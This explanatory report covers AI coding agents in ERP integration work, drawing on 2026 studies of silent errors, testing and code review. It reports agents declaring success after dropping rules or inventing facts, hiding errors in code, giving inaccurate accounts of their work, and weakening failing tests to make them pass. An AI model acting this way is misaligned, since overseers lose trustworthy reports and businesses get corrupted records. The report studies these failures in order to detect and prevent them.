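In one scenario, a customer needs 40 chairs within 7 days for at most $12,000, and another needs 30 within 10 days for at most $9,000. The company's policy requires a gross margin of at least 25% and forbids raising the list price. Both budgets allow at most $300 a chair, so a chair may cost the company no more than $225. The agent has to decide which customer gets the chairs in stock, how many to manufacture and where to buy the parts. If it buys parts at express prices and a chair ends up costing $240, the margin falls to 20%.

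Since Odoo doesn't enforce the margin policy, Ivanov and colleagues used a program to check the result of each run instead of relying on error messages or the agent's own account. After the run, the program compared the final contents of Odoo's database with the correct outcome to check whether the agent had met the constraints, found the cheapest solution, followed the policies and linked related documents, such as a purchase order and the sales order it served.

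As the scenarios became harder, the agent's plans first became more expensive than necessary, then broke constraints, and links between documents went missing. GPT-5's business plans were about as good as Claude's or better, but it made more mistakes calling Odoo's functions and scored lower overall. A newer model that calls the functions correctly would not have that disadvantage, but it might not plan any better.

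Ivanov and colleagues describe four types of failure. The agent took careless shortcuts in code, invented facts about the business, dropped rules it had been given, and declared success anyway. It invented a fact when it had to scrap circuit boards damaged by condensation. The boards were in the warehouse with all the others, but the agent assumed that damp boards must be in a fridge. When it found no storage location with that name, it concluded that somebody had already thrown the boards away. It dropped a rule when it planned an employee's holiday and split up days that the policy said must be consecutive.

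The best example of a shortcut comes from a task in which the agent could order only from American vendors. Odoo's vendor records have a country field, and a correct program would select the vendors whose country is the United States. The agent instead wrote a condition that accepted any vendor whose name contained "American", "Northern", "Catalyst" or one of several other words. It had presumably seen these words in the vendor list and guessed. This condition would accept a Canadian company called Northern Timber and reject an Ohio supplier whose name contained none of the words.

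After that, the agent saw no sign of its mistake. The condition was valid Python, so it ran and returned a list of vendors, as the agent expected. Odoo had no rule about American vendors, so it would accept a purchase order to a foreign company like any other. The agent would have had to look up the vendors' countries to find the error, and it had already skipped that step. It took the absence of error messages as evidence that it had followed the policy, and reported success.

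Ivanov and colleagues suspect that training strengthens this habit. Models learn to code on tasks where code counts as successful if it passes tests and runs without errors, and they may apply the same standard to tasks where the code is only a means to an end. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

A reviewer who read the vendor condition would probably spot the problem at once. In this experiment, however, the agent changed the data directly with scripts it wrote in a temporary folder. A reviewer who looked only at the resulting purchase orders would have to know where each vendor is based to spot the problem. In an integration project, the condition would more likely become part of an interface. Somebody could read it there before release, but if nobody did, it would run for every order until somebody read it.

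A team can also make the ERP system enforce the rule. If Odoo refused purchase orders to vendors outside the United States, the agent would get an error message and could choose a different vendor. This works for rules that someone has thought of and can state precisely. Ivanov and colleagues point out that such guardrails deal with one failure at a time.

The experiment is small, newer models have overtaken the two it used, and its results don't include how often each type of failure occurred. Newer work suggests that the problem persists. Microsoft built ThinkingBox, a benchmark of 507 business tasks, to catch agents that confirm work they haven't done. In its example, an agent tells a customer that it has added a special request to a booking, but the field in the booking record is empty. Snorkel AI tests recent models on revenue operations tasks involving internal controls and updates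 to business records. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, completed 18.4% of them. Neither benchmark tests ERP coding, and benchmark designers look for tasks that models find hard, so 18.4% isn't a reliable estimate of the success rate for ordinary orders.

### Code that hides its own failures

An agent can also write code that hides a reported error. Suppose it builds a program that sends the web shop's invoices to the ERP system, and the ERP system rejects an invoice because the accounting period is closed. If the program catches the rejection, writes it to a log that nobody reads and reports success to the web shop, the shop marks the invoice as transferred.

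In *AIRA*, Parris (2026) built a scanner that looks for code that conceals failures, and ran it on 955 files from changes attributed to AI and 955 human-written files in the same programming languages and of similar size. It found 0.435 serious cases per file in the AI group and 0.242 in the human group, or 1.8 times as many. The largest difference was in code that catches an error and carries on, with 263 findings in the AI group and 185 in the human group. The human group had more findings for unsupervised background tasks, with 96 against 80.

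Parris proposes that the difference comes from training, in which people rate a program that crashes lower than one that returns something. His comparison can't show this, and he acknowledges that doing so would take an experiment comparing models before and after such training. He is also the sole author and designed the scanner around his own hypothesis. Some of the flagged code may be intentional, since an interface should sometimes skip a bad record and continue. The files were in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, so the ratio may not hold for ABAP or AL, though many interfaces outside the ERP system use those three languages.

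The wording of a task can encourage an agent to hide errors. An agent asked to make the nightly import "run without errors" can comply by catching every error. If the task instead says that the import must list each rejected invoice and stop after ten rejections, hiding errors no longer meets the requirements.

### Errors in real repositories

In *AI-Generated Code Issues*, Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) studied what developers complained about in their own work, rather than tasks chosen by benchmark designers. They searched GitHub for commits, the saved edits that make up a change, with messages such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot". They read 914 candidates from January 2022 to October 2025 and confirmed 230. They also examined 299 ChatGPT conversations that developers had shared, and interviewed 20 people who use AI coding tools.

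The resulting list has 87 types of issue in eight groups. The largest group, functional correctness, accounts for 38.8% of the cases. In these, the code runs but does the wrong thing or only part of what the developer asked for. About a quarter of the cases are errors that a compiler or similar check can report, including nearly 70 calls to functions or attributes that don't exist. Code that works but is hard to maintain accounts for 11.8%. The rest concern configuration, user interfaces, performance, tests and documentation.

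None of the examples comes from an ERP system, but many have an obvious counterpart in one. The right-hand column below is illustrative:

| What the AI tool did | What it could look like in an ERP interface |
|---|---|
| Updated a software library and made up the checksum for the new version | Makes up an account number or tax code |
| Called an existing function that did something else | Reads the gross price instead of the net price |
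| Assumed that a list of items was always present | Fails on an order without any lines |
| Sorted the options in a poll alphabetically for no reason | Changes the order in which payments settle open invoices |
| Removed functions it had written earlier while adding support for new data types | Loses the handling of returns while adding discounts |

The made-up checksum did limited damage because a script compares it with the downloaded file and rejects a mismatch. A made-up account number is harder to catch because the ERP system reports it only if no account has that number. If the number belongs to another account, the system books the amount there.

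Wrong overall approaches to a problem appeared 54 times in the conversations but only 7 times in the commits. Tufano and colleagues think this is because developers rarely commit code whose logic is visibly wrong. They collected the two sources in different ways, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the explanation makes sense. In those conversations, a developer tried the code, saw that it didn't work and said so. A team that releases changes nobody has looked at loses this check.

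Of the 20 people interviewed, 19 mentioned code that is valid but contains subtle mistakes that simple inspection tends to miss, and 16 said the tools leave out requested features. Eight thought many faults resemble those of human developers. Nearly all had also seen some that seemed specific to AI.

The percentages probably understate silent errors, because they cover only what developers noticed and wrote down. The researchers also found the conversations partly by searching for apologies from the AI, and that search would miss errors the AI hadn't acknowledged. The percentages don't measure how often AI-written code is wrong, because the researchers collected only cases in which something had gone wrong.

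The researchers could identify the cause of 186 of the issues. Models lost track of long conversations in 28 cases, made up functions in 27 and ignored instructions in 24. The most common cause, with 43 cases, was a request that left out some of the requirements, and another 24 requests were ambiguous. A stronger model may infer the developer's intent better, but it can't reliably infer a rule that only someone in sales knows.

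## Tests that catch errors in integration code

To find a silent error, somebody has to compare the result with a record or rule that shows what it should have been. Integration projects can use several such comparisons, which catch different errors. An agent can write and run many of these tests itself, but if it has misunderstood the task, it is likely to write the wrong expected results into them.

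### A retry that posts invoices twice

Suppose a wholesaler's billing system sends 10,000 customer invoices a day to the ERP system, each for €2,000. The interface gives every message a reference number, and the ERP system rejects a message if it has already received one with the same number. On a normal day, 50 messages time out because the ERP system takes more than 30 seconds to answer, and the interface puts those invoices on an error list. A clerk looks up each one, finds that the ERP system has posted it, and ticks it off.

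To save the clerk this work, a developer asks an agent to make the interface retry after a timeout. The agent adds a loop that calls the existing send function again. That function creates a new reference number every time it runs, so the ERP system treats the second message as a new invoice and posts it. By evening the error list is empty, but the system has posted 50 invoices twice, and the ledger shows €100,000 of revenue and customer debt that doesn't exist.

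The retry would be correct if a timeout meant that the message had never arrived. Nothing in the interface's code contradicts that assumption. The table shows how seven kinds of check would deal with it:

| Check | What goes in | Test oracle | Result for the retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler and static analysis | The source code, without running it | Language rules and known bad patterns | Passes |
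| Unit test | One function, with a stand-in for the ERP system | Values that the test's author expects | Passes |
| Contract test | Single messages | The agreed message format | Passes |
| Replay | Recorded production messages | The postings from the original day | Fails if the replay includes late answers |
| Comparison with the old system | The same input for both versions | The old version's output | Fails on the same condition |
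| Reconciliation | Counts and totals from both systems | The billing system's records | Finds 10,050 postings for 10,000 invoices |
| Trial run of the business process | A few dozen business cases | What the accounts staff expect | Probably passes |

### Why the first three checks pass

Static analysis adds to the compiler's checks by searching the code for patterns that often cause errors. The ABAP test cockpit, for example, can look for slow database queries and ignored error codes. These checks take little time and cover lines that no test runs. They would catch a misspelled field in the retry, but the agent's loop is valid code. Whether the loop can safely create a new reference number depends on what the ERP system has done by the time the interface times out, which the interface's source code doesn't show.

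Some errors appear only when the program runs. Li, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-in-the-Loop*, give the example of NumPy, a Python library whose two major versions accept the same function call but apply different internal constraints. They argue that migration agents should build a running environment and test the code there. Such a test would expose the NumPy problem because it raises an error, but it could miss problems that raise no error, such as a duplicate invoice.

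A unit test runs one function in isolation. It shouldn't post real invoices, so the developer replaces the ERP system with a mock, a stand-in that returns prepared answers. To test the retry, the developer sets the mock to return a timeout to the first call and a success to the second, then checks that the interface marks the invoice as sent. The test passes even if the retry would post the invoice twice in the real system, because the mock keeps no ledger that would show the duplicate. Unit tests are much better at catching errors in calculations, such as rounding the tax on an invoice with three lines.

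Coding agents seem to use mocks often. According to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), 36% of test commits by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of those by others. A mock is useful only if it behaves like the system it replaces. If an agent's code wrongly treats a timeout as a lost message and its mock does the same, the test won't catch the mistake.

A contract test checks each message individually against the format that the two systems' owners agreed on. It catches a renamed field, a missing currency or a date in the wrong order, which can occur when two teams change their systems separately. The second invoice message has none of these defects. If the contract requires every message to have a unique reference number, the new number complies, whereas reusing the old one would not. The owners could add a rule about repeated messages, but only if they anticipate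 the problem.

An agent can run all three checks within its loop. The developer therefore gets the retry back with every test passed.

### Checks that look at the ledger

For a replay, the team records a day's production messages, restores a test system to its state at the start of that day, and sends the messages through the new version. The team must first disconnect the test system from banks and customers and mask personal data. Recorded messages include cases few people would think to invent, such as a credit note larger than the invoice it corrects.

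A plain replay would probably still miss the duplicate invoices, because the test system carries no other load and answers within a second, so no message times out. The team has to create the delay with a small program between the interface and the ERP test system. This program passes on the invoice, waits until the ERP system has posted it, and holds back the answer for more than 30 seconds. The interface then retries, the invoice appears twice in the test ledger, and the test fails. The test must count the postings in the ledger, because the interface's log shows only a timeout followed by a success.

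Delaying answers on purpose is better than relying on a sample of messages. A random sample of 100 messages, replayed with their original delays, has a 61% chance of containing none of the day's late answers.

In a comparison with the old system that includes the late answers, the old interface posts 10,000 invoices and leaves 50 on the error list, while the new one posts 10,050 and leaves none. The team expects the empty error list, since that was the purpose of the change, and someone in a hurry might assume that the 50 extra postings are part of it. The comparison also works only where the old system is right.

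Reconciliation can catch duplicate postings caused by timeouts even if nobody anticipated the timeouts. If the billing system ends the day with 10,000 invoices worth €20 million and the ERP system has 10,050 postings worth €20.1 million, matching them by the billing system's invoice number identifies the 50 duplicates. Comparing the ERP postings' reference numbers with the interface's log would miss the duplicates, because both contain 10,050 numbers.

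Reconciliation in production finds the error only after the ERP system has posted the invoices. A daily check limits the duplicates to €100,000, but a monthly check lets them reach €2 million over 20 working days. The difference is also only 0.5%, so a tolerance of 1% would hide it. Errors can also cancel out. If 50 other invoices had gone missing, both the count and the total would still match. Matching totals don't show whether the amounts went to the right accounts, so shipping fees booked as furniture revenue would pass.

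In a trial run, people from sales and accounts take a few dozen cases from order to payment in a test system. Because they judge the results by what they know of the business, this is the best of the seven checks for errors of meaning. Someone who sells chairs will probably notice that an order for ten boxes has become an order for ten chairs. A trial run is likely to miss rare technical events, though. Even if late answers were as common as in production, 30 trial invoices would have an 86% chance of including none. The team can force one late answer during the trial and ask the accounts staff to check that customer's balance.

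### A key that makes repeated messages harmless

The interface should give an invoice the same reference number on every attempt to send it. Developers call this number an idempotency key because it allows the message to be repeated without further effect. The simplest key here is the billing system's invoice number, which stays the same even if the interface crashes and restarts between attempts.

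The receiving side then works as follows:

1. The ERP system looks for the key among those it has already processed.
2. If the key is new, the system posts the invoice and saves the key in the same database transaction.
3. If it already has the key, it posts nothing and returns the document number of the first posting.

Step 2 saves the key and posts the invoice in a single transaction so that a crash can't leave only one of them done. If the system saved the key first and crashed before posting, it would treat the retry as a duplicate and the invoice would be missing from the ledger. If it posted first and crashed before saving the key, the retry would post the invoice again. The database must also refuse to store the same key twice, in case two copies of a message arrive at the same moment.

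The wholesaler's ERP system already does part of this by rejecting reference numbers it has already received. The interface only has to reuse the number when it resends an invoice and treat the rejection "already posted" as a success. If it treats the rejection as an error, the 50 invoices return to the error list, which is a nuisance but doesn't falsify the accounts.

The key should identify the invoice, not its contents, because a customer may order the same goods for the same amount twice in a day. If a known key arrives with a different amount, the system should report an error so that a person can investigate.

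The repaired interface needs two tests, and both must end with the invoice posted exactly once. In the first test, the ERP system posts the invoice but responds late. In the second, the initial message never reaches the ERP system. The second test is necessary because an interface that never retries would pass the first.

### Migrations checked against the old system

In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026) took the business rules from an ERP system's old code and used them to check an agent's work. The system manages shopping malls, has been in production for over two decades and has more than 200 client companies. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, moved 12 of the system's features from Visual Basic 6 to C#.

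Alves, who maintains the system, read the old code and listed the 160 business rules and 171 database operations in those features. The agent then migrated each feature in one session without human feedback. Afterwards, Alves ran both versions, compared their database writes, and checked every rule on the list.

| Complexity of the feature | Features | Rules and operations | Equivalent in the new version |
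|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 75 | 92% |
| Medium | 4 | 126 | 81% |
| High | 2 | 130 | 47% |
| Total | 12 | 331 | 70% |

The agent took 59 minutes for all 12 features and used about $50 worth of tokens. Of its 100 failures, 94 were omissions, although the agent had access to the old code, and six were incorrect implementations. It left out whole neighbouring functions, such as reports and imports, as well as single rules and database operations. It was especially likely to miss rules in the code behind screen forms. Tests based on the new code would miss most of the omissions, because people don't write tests for functions they don't know about. Alves could find the omissions because the list came from the old system.

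One failure closely resembles the double invoices. When a mobile device synchronized its data, the old program checked whether a record existed, then updated it or created a new one. The migrated program always created a new one, so it duplicated records. In another case, the old program emailed the approvers of a purchase request and kept the request pending until they approved it. The new program sent no email and created the request without waiting for approval.

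A second engineer checked the 160 rules independently and agreed with Alves on 149 of them, so the count seems reliable. But the results come from one system, with one attempt per feature. The 70% figure is for first drafts, and an agent that received the list of failures would presumably fix many of them.

*Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes a more automatic comparison at American Express. A conventional program translates COBOL code into Java. Both versions then run with simulated files and databases, and another program compares which blocks of code they entered, which external operations they performed and their final values. Six search methods look for inputs that reach new parts of the code. When these methods stop making progress, an AI agent proposes the same edit to both versions so that tests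 can reach a blocked part. The system keeps the edit only if it adds coverage and the two versions still match.

On an in-house program of 4,114 lines, all 166 test cases matched, and they covered 397 of the 432 branches (91.9%). Whenever the versions differed, the agent proposed a repair to the translator or the test set-up, so the perfect score is for the final result and doesn't show how often the first translation was right. On one of two open-source programs, the tests covered only 74.0% of branches, although coverage on both is described in the paper's abstract as "nearly complete".

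Ferenczi and colleagues acknowledge that a new program that matches the old one also keeps its bugs. They consider this right for a one-to-one migration, because the maintainers would otherwise have to investigate every difference. Their comparison also ignores some differences in how COBOL and Java round numbers, and a finance department would want to check for these.

In *CodeMeepo*, Habibi, Wu and colleagues (2026) used agents to port a program that manages optical modules in network switches from Python to Rust. They wrote 105 tests that check only the program's external behaviour, so the same tests can run on both versions. The agents' Rust version eventually passed all 105. During the work, a separate agent compared the two versions component by component and found four behaviours that none of the tests exercised, such as waiting for the port configuration to be complete before starting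 up. An ERP team could likewise write tests for the behaviour it knows about and use the old code to list the rest.

### Whether agents' changes come with tests

For *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) tried to measure whether a change comes with a check that fits it. They matched 1,454 pull requests by agents with 1,454 by people from the same repositories, created within 90 days of each other and as similar in size as possible. A change to an interface, for example, should come with an integration test. A language model judged three kinds of work, and a fixed rule decided whether changed program logic had a unit test. The table shows the share of relevant changes that lacked a matching check:

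| Work and matching check | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement and evidence of acceptance | 64.8% | 74.0% |
| System behaviour and system test | 56.8% | 70.1% |
| Interface and integration test | 61.2% | 64.5% |
| Program logic and unit test | 42.3% | 48.4% |

Agents did better in every row, although Dautovi and Wu had expected them to do worse. The difference for interfaces was not statistically significant in their main analysis.

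VeeReview did not meet the study's standard for agreement with human labels. Two people labelled 25 of the pull requests by hand, and the study's plan required VeeReview's verdicts to match the final labels at least 80% of the time in every row. They matched between 4% and 60% of the time. The two people also had little agreement with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.154, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In another test, about a quarter of the verdicts changed when the researchers ran VeeReview on the same pull requests again.

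The rule for unit tests gives the same result every time, but it counts an existing test file with a similar name without checking that the test runs the changed code. After Dautovi and Wu allowed for the size of the changes and whether they linked to an issue, the agents' advantage on unit tests was no longer distinguishable from zero. The study therefore doesn't support the suspicion that agents skip tests more often than people, but it's weak evidence that they test more.

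Moran (2026) found in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* that agents changed tests in 49.6% of the pull requests in which they changed code. Existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines that agents changed in Java, but only 27.0% in Python. When agents supplied tests, coverage increased in about a third of the Java pull requests and fewer than a quarter of the Python ones.

Coverage is an easy standard to meet. The unit test for the invoice retry, for example, runs every line of the retry code. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) reports that when code is already faulty, coverage is a poor guide to whether the tests will find the fault.

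### Tests that repeat the code's mistake

The agent wrote the retry code on the assumption that a timeout means a lost message. If it also writes the tests, it will probably build the same assumption into the mock. It might even add a test requiring the second message to have a new reference number. That test passes today but will fail once a developer repairs the interface, and the developer will then have to work out whether the test or the repair is wrong.

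Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often generated tests protect a fault in this way. They planted small faults in 145 pull requests from three open-source Python projects and kept only the faults that the projects' own tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, then wrote tests from the faulty code without seeing the correct version. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests passed only with the faulty behaviour, while 2.4% to 4.8% exposed the fault. Most of the others passed on both versions or failed on both. In one case, the fault made a normal function call raise an error, and the test passed only if the call raised that error.

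At the end of the project history that the researchers studied, 83% to 91% of the tests that had required a fault still required one.

Such results are likely because the model revised each test until it passed on the code it had, as common test generators do. That is reasonable for detecting later changes in behaviour, but such a test is no evidence that the original behaviour was correct. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports that a similarly low share, 2.98%, of the tests that models wrote from buggy code exposed the bug.

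Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, isolated the effect of having written the code on the tests a model writes. They collected faulty solutions to short programming tasks from five models, leaving out solutions with obvious faults. Each model then wrote tests either in a continued session, where the faulty code appeared as its own answer, or in a new session with only the task description. Tests from the continued session found about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests from the new session.

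The number of tests didn't explain the gap. One prompting method made Claude Haiku write almost twice as many tests, but they found fewer faults than the tests it wrote from the description alone. Giving the models the description along with the code hardly helped. Once a model could see the code, it seemed to take the expected results from it. The models were mostly small and the tasks much shorter than an ERP interface, so the percentages may not carry over to ERP projects, but the gap was in the same direction for all five models.

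An agent's own tests are still worth having. In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) examined a 21,000-line tool written entirely by Claude, including 1,467 tests. Leith searched the session transcripts for test runs that failed and later passed after an edit, because errors fixed before a commit leave no trace in the code's history. On 15 of 105 occasions when Claude generated code (14.3%), the tests caught a real error. Eight of these errors were in the tests and four were in the program. In the other three cases, Claude changed the program correctly but did not update a test.

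The tests caught a program error on about 4% of these occasions. The transcripts don't show how many errors the tests missed, and they come from a single project, with some missing. Leith also checked what Claude told its user and found at least one inaccuracy in roughly one in every four or five responses. Claude reported simple facts, such as the number of tests passed, correctly about 94% of the time, so a reviewer should take test results from the test runner, not from the agent's summary.

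*The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) concludes that Claude's tests are no weaker than people's. It cites a comparison in which a language model's tests detected 69% of real Python bugs, against 17.2% for the projects' existing tests. The model had the bug report and the fix, so it knew what the program should have done, whereas an agent testing its own new interface usually has only its own reading of the task.

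### Independent authors, locked tests and planted faults

The obvious remedy is to have someone else write the tests, which can be the same model in a new session. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a verifier that started in a new session detected 11 of 46 planted faults more reliably than the tests written by the agent that built the software. The builder's tests did better on one fault, and the two tied on the other 34. A verifier from a different provider did worse than the same-model verifier, so switching providers does not guarantee better tests.

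An agent that writes tests in a new session is not influenced by the code, but it is still influenced by the task description. If the developer wrote "resend invoices that were lost in a timeout", a second agent will also assume that an invoice that timed out never reached the ledger. A better instruction states the business rule that every invoice must appear in the ledger exactly once, even if the connection fails. Someone from accounts can write that rule without reading any code.

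Such a rule also suits property-based testing, in which a program generates many inputs and checks that the rule holds for all of them. *Spec-Driven PBT* (2026) compared two ways for an agent to derive the rules, from the specification and from the code, on 25 applications. Together the two methods found 169 bugs, nearly 60% of which were found by one method and missed by the other. Tests from the specification tended to try sequences of operations and several users, while tests from the code tried awkward inputs on single routines. A late answer followed by a retry is a sequence, so the specification is the more promising source here, but a team with time for both would find more bugs.

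Independent tests can still miss most faults. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) gave models an explicit description of the intended behaviour and inputs known to trigger the faults, but the corrected tests detected at most about 30% of the faults. People need to check the tests' expected results, at least for interfaces that can post to the ledger.

An agent that can edit a failing test can weaken it until it passes. *Introducing Consort* (2026) describes a system that locks the approved tests while the agent works and flags any attempt to delete or weaken one. The system records success only when the test runner reports it. If a new requirement replaces an old one, a separate step is allowed to change the affected tests. The design is sensible, but a description of it doesn't show how many errors it prevents.

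CodeMeepo also forbade its agents to edit its 105 tests, and the researchers used an untouched copy for the final score. Another multi-agent system with the same model passed only 53. Protecting the tests doesn't explain the whole difference, because CodeMeepo also worked in smaller steps and had to pass the relevant tests at each one. Protection also keeps wrong tests in place. If the approved tests include the one that requires a new reference number, the agent can't repair the interface until a person changes that test.

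Mutation testing measures how well tests detect faults. A tool plants small faults in the code, for example by turning a "greater than" into a "less than", and counts how many make a test fail. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) did this with 1,962 faults in code that agents had changed. The agents' own tests caught 68.1%, compared with 45.6% for the tests already in the same files. The benchmark's hidden tests caught 77.1%.

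The 68.1% comes from mutation testing, which treats the present code as correct and measures whether the tests detect changes to it. The 14% that Konstantinou and colleagues found comes from an experiment on whether the tests detect a mistake already in the code, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

In the invoice retry example, one possible planted fault makes the second message reuse the first reference number, which would fix the existing bug. If a test checks for a new number, it fails, and the tool counts that as a success for the tests. If no test fails, the tool reports a gap, and a developer who investigates it has to find out which reference number the second message should carry.

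## What human and AI reviewers catch

A reviewer who reads only the lines the agent edited will probably approve the faulty invoice retry, because the new loop looks correct. To find the mistake, the reviewer has to open the send function, which the agent didn't change, and know how the ERP system recognizes repeated messages.

### What the edited lines can't show

A reviewer can spot many mistakes in the edited lines, such as an account number written directly into the code, an error that the program catches and ignores, or a condition that picks American vendors by name. But the reviewer has to check the specification to find out whether a price is per box or per chair, if anyone wrote that down, and the data to find out whether some orders arrive without a delivery date. To find out how the ERP system treats a duplicate message, the reviewer has to look in that system, ask someone who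 knows it, or test it.

Reviewers' comments give some idea of how often they look beyond the change. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, used a program to check 92,042 comments on agents' changes in 2,034 GitHub repositories. About 6.5% of the comments named an existing function, file or similar item outside the change. In one case, an agent had edited documentation, and the reviewer pointed to a more commonly used version of a function in a file the agent hadn't touched. The odds of such a comment were about 35% higher for each tenfold increase in the number of code files in the repository. People's changes showed a similar pattern. The program missed many references, so the true share is higher, and it couldn't count reviewers who looked at other code without mentioning it.

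In an ERP project, most of the expensive questions reach beyond the edited lines. A reviewer could start with these:

| What to check | Question | Where to find the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Account assignment | Does every amount reach the right account, including fees, discounts and tax? | The accounting rules and a test posting |
| Units and currencies | Are these boxes or chairs, net or gross prices, and how many decimals does the currency have? | The interface specification and product records |
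| Authorization | Does the program check that this user may see or change the record? | The code, and a test with a restricted user |
| Repeated messages | What happens if the same message arrives twice, late or never? | The receiving system, and a test with delayed answers |
| Locking | Can two programs change the same record at once? | The other programs that write to it |
| Effects on other modules | Who reads the fields that this program writes? | A search for uses of those fields, and the departments concerned |

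Locking is probably the easiest of these to forget. Suppose the furniture maker has 40 chairs in stock, and the web-shop program and the phone-order program both read that number at once. Each reserves 30 chairs and writes back that 10 are left. The system now shows 10 free chairs, although the company has promised 60 and owns 40. A lock would make one program wait for the other. In SAP, such locks are generally voluntary. A program should request one before it changes a record, but it can still make the change without one.

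An agent that leaves out the request produces code that runs and passes its tests, because the tests process one order at a time. The reviewer has to notice that a line is missing, which is harder than noticing a wrong one. Most of the failures that Alves and colleagues counted in their ERP migration were omissions. A checklist helps reviewers find them, since they can't be seen by reading the code alone.

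### Who reviews agents' changes

AI agents review many of the changes that agents make. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,616 changes by agents with 5,574 by people in the same public repositories. About 71% of the agents' changes received a review. Of those, agents alone reviewed 57.6%, people alone reviewed 8.1%, and both reviewed the remaining 34.3%. Of the reviewed changes by people, agents alone reviewed 52.9% and people alone reviewed 25.2%.

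The 8.1% figure leaves out changes that people and agents reviewed together. Of all changes, including those nobody reviewed, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of those written by agents and 31% of those written by people. About 26% of people's comments on agents' changes gave instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with less than 2% of their comments on people's changes. Most of the other comments fell into a broad category that includes both detailed criticism and "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

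Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, measured who took part in reviews across 2,860 public repositories. The table gives the average project's merged changes, so a small project counts as much as a large one:

| People in the review thread | Agents' changes | People's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who started the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
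| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Agents' changes get more independent review than people's only if the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer. With that developer included, 65.5% of agents' changes had a human reviewer, compared with 48% of people's. If the agent is instead considered a tool and the developer the author, the developer is checking their own work, and the figure for agents' changes drops to 25.4%.

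In this report, an agent's change counts as reviewed if the developer who set the task has read all of it. By that definition, between 34.5% and 74.6% of the agents' changes were unreviewed, depending on how many of the developers in the table's second row read the code. Taking part in the thread doesn't show that they did, because a developer may only have asked the agent to fix a failing check. Other developers may have read everything without commenting. It is better for a company to record who read the code than to infer it later from comments.

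Across all merged changes in these public projects, Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of agents' changes without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, slightly below the rate for people's changes. But at the company He and colleagues studied, human review became less common over a similar period. Open-source maintainers can leave a change waiting as long as they like, which may explain part of the difference.

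Review can also become less thorough while the share of reviewed changes stays the same. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined more than 2,000 repositories from AI developers and related projects. Humans reviewed about 80% of changes without visible AI use in both early 2024 and spring 2026. But the number of human comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of its early-2024 level for these changes, and to 36% of that level for changes with visible AI use.

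Over the same period, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. If reviewers had written as many comments as before, their comments per line would have fallen to about 35% of the old rate. People therefore seem to comment about as much as they used to, but on almost three times as much code. The comparison is rough because the two measurements cover somewhat different sets of changes.

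Accounts that had merged at least 300 changes in one quarter had the lowest review rates. In recent quarters, people reviewed fewer than 30% of these accounts' changes. Some ERP work may look similar, particularly mass conversions in which an agent edits thousands of old programs.

Reviewers also report a heavier workload. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 people, in which 77.8% said they had more changes to review since agents' changes became common in their projects, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. Most respondents had also added conditions that a change must meet before they start reading it. Two thirds want the tests to pass first, and more than half want a clear description. About 65% are more likely to postpone or skip a change with a vague, generic description. An agent can write a long description that is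 still vague, so the developer should check that it states the business rule.

### Whether review finds defects

Researchers disagreed about the value of review long before coding agents. McIntosh and colleagues (2014) studied three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK, and found that parts of the software with less review had more defects after release. Czerwonka and colleagues (2015) argued from experience at Microsoft that reviewers often don't find the functional defects that should stop a change. Older research that Farrag summarizes supports their point, since most of the problems reviewers found made code harder to understand or modify but didn't affect what it did.

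Both can be right, because a developer who expects a colleague to read the code may write it more carefully, and clearer code is easier to change later without breaking it. Review would then reduce defects even if reviewers rarely pointed one out. But the link in the open-source projects may have another cause, such as a deadline that leads people both to skip review and to write careless code.

Later research suggests that the choice of reviewer matters. According to Farrag's summary, parts of a program had more defects after release when more of their reviewers lacked experience with that part. The share of reviewers' comments that were useful also rose as they gained experience in their first year, and fell when a change touched more files. These are also correlations, but they suggest that an ERP team gains little by adding reviewers from another department two weeks before the cutover.

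*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei et al., 2026) analyzes 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Human reviewers attached ready-made replacement code to 25,673 of their conversations, and only 616 of these suggestions (2.4%) concerned a defect. That understates how many defects they found, since a reviewer may describe a serious problem in words and leave the fix to the author. Questions about what a change was for made up 31% of human comments on people's code but only 17% of those on agents' code, perhaps because reviewers don't expect a useful answer from an agent.

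A reviewer's questions about why code works as it does can reveal defects that nobody was looking for. If a reviewer asks why a retry needs a new reference number, the developer has to find out, and will probably discover that it doesn't need one.

*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether approved changes work. It took 30 merged agent changes that were supposed to make software faster and ran the code before and after each one. Eighteen delivered the improvement, three fell short of the claim, and nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. In 14 of the 30, the program also behaved differently on inputs that the tests didn't cover.

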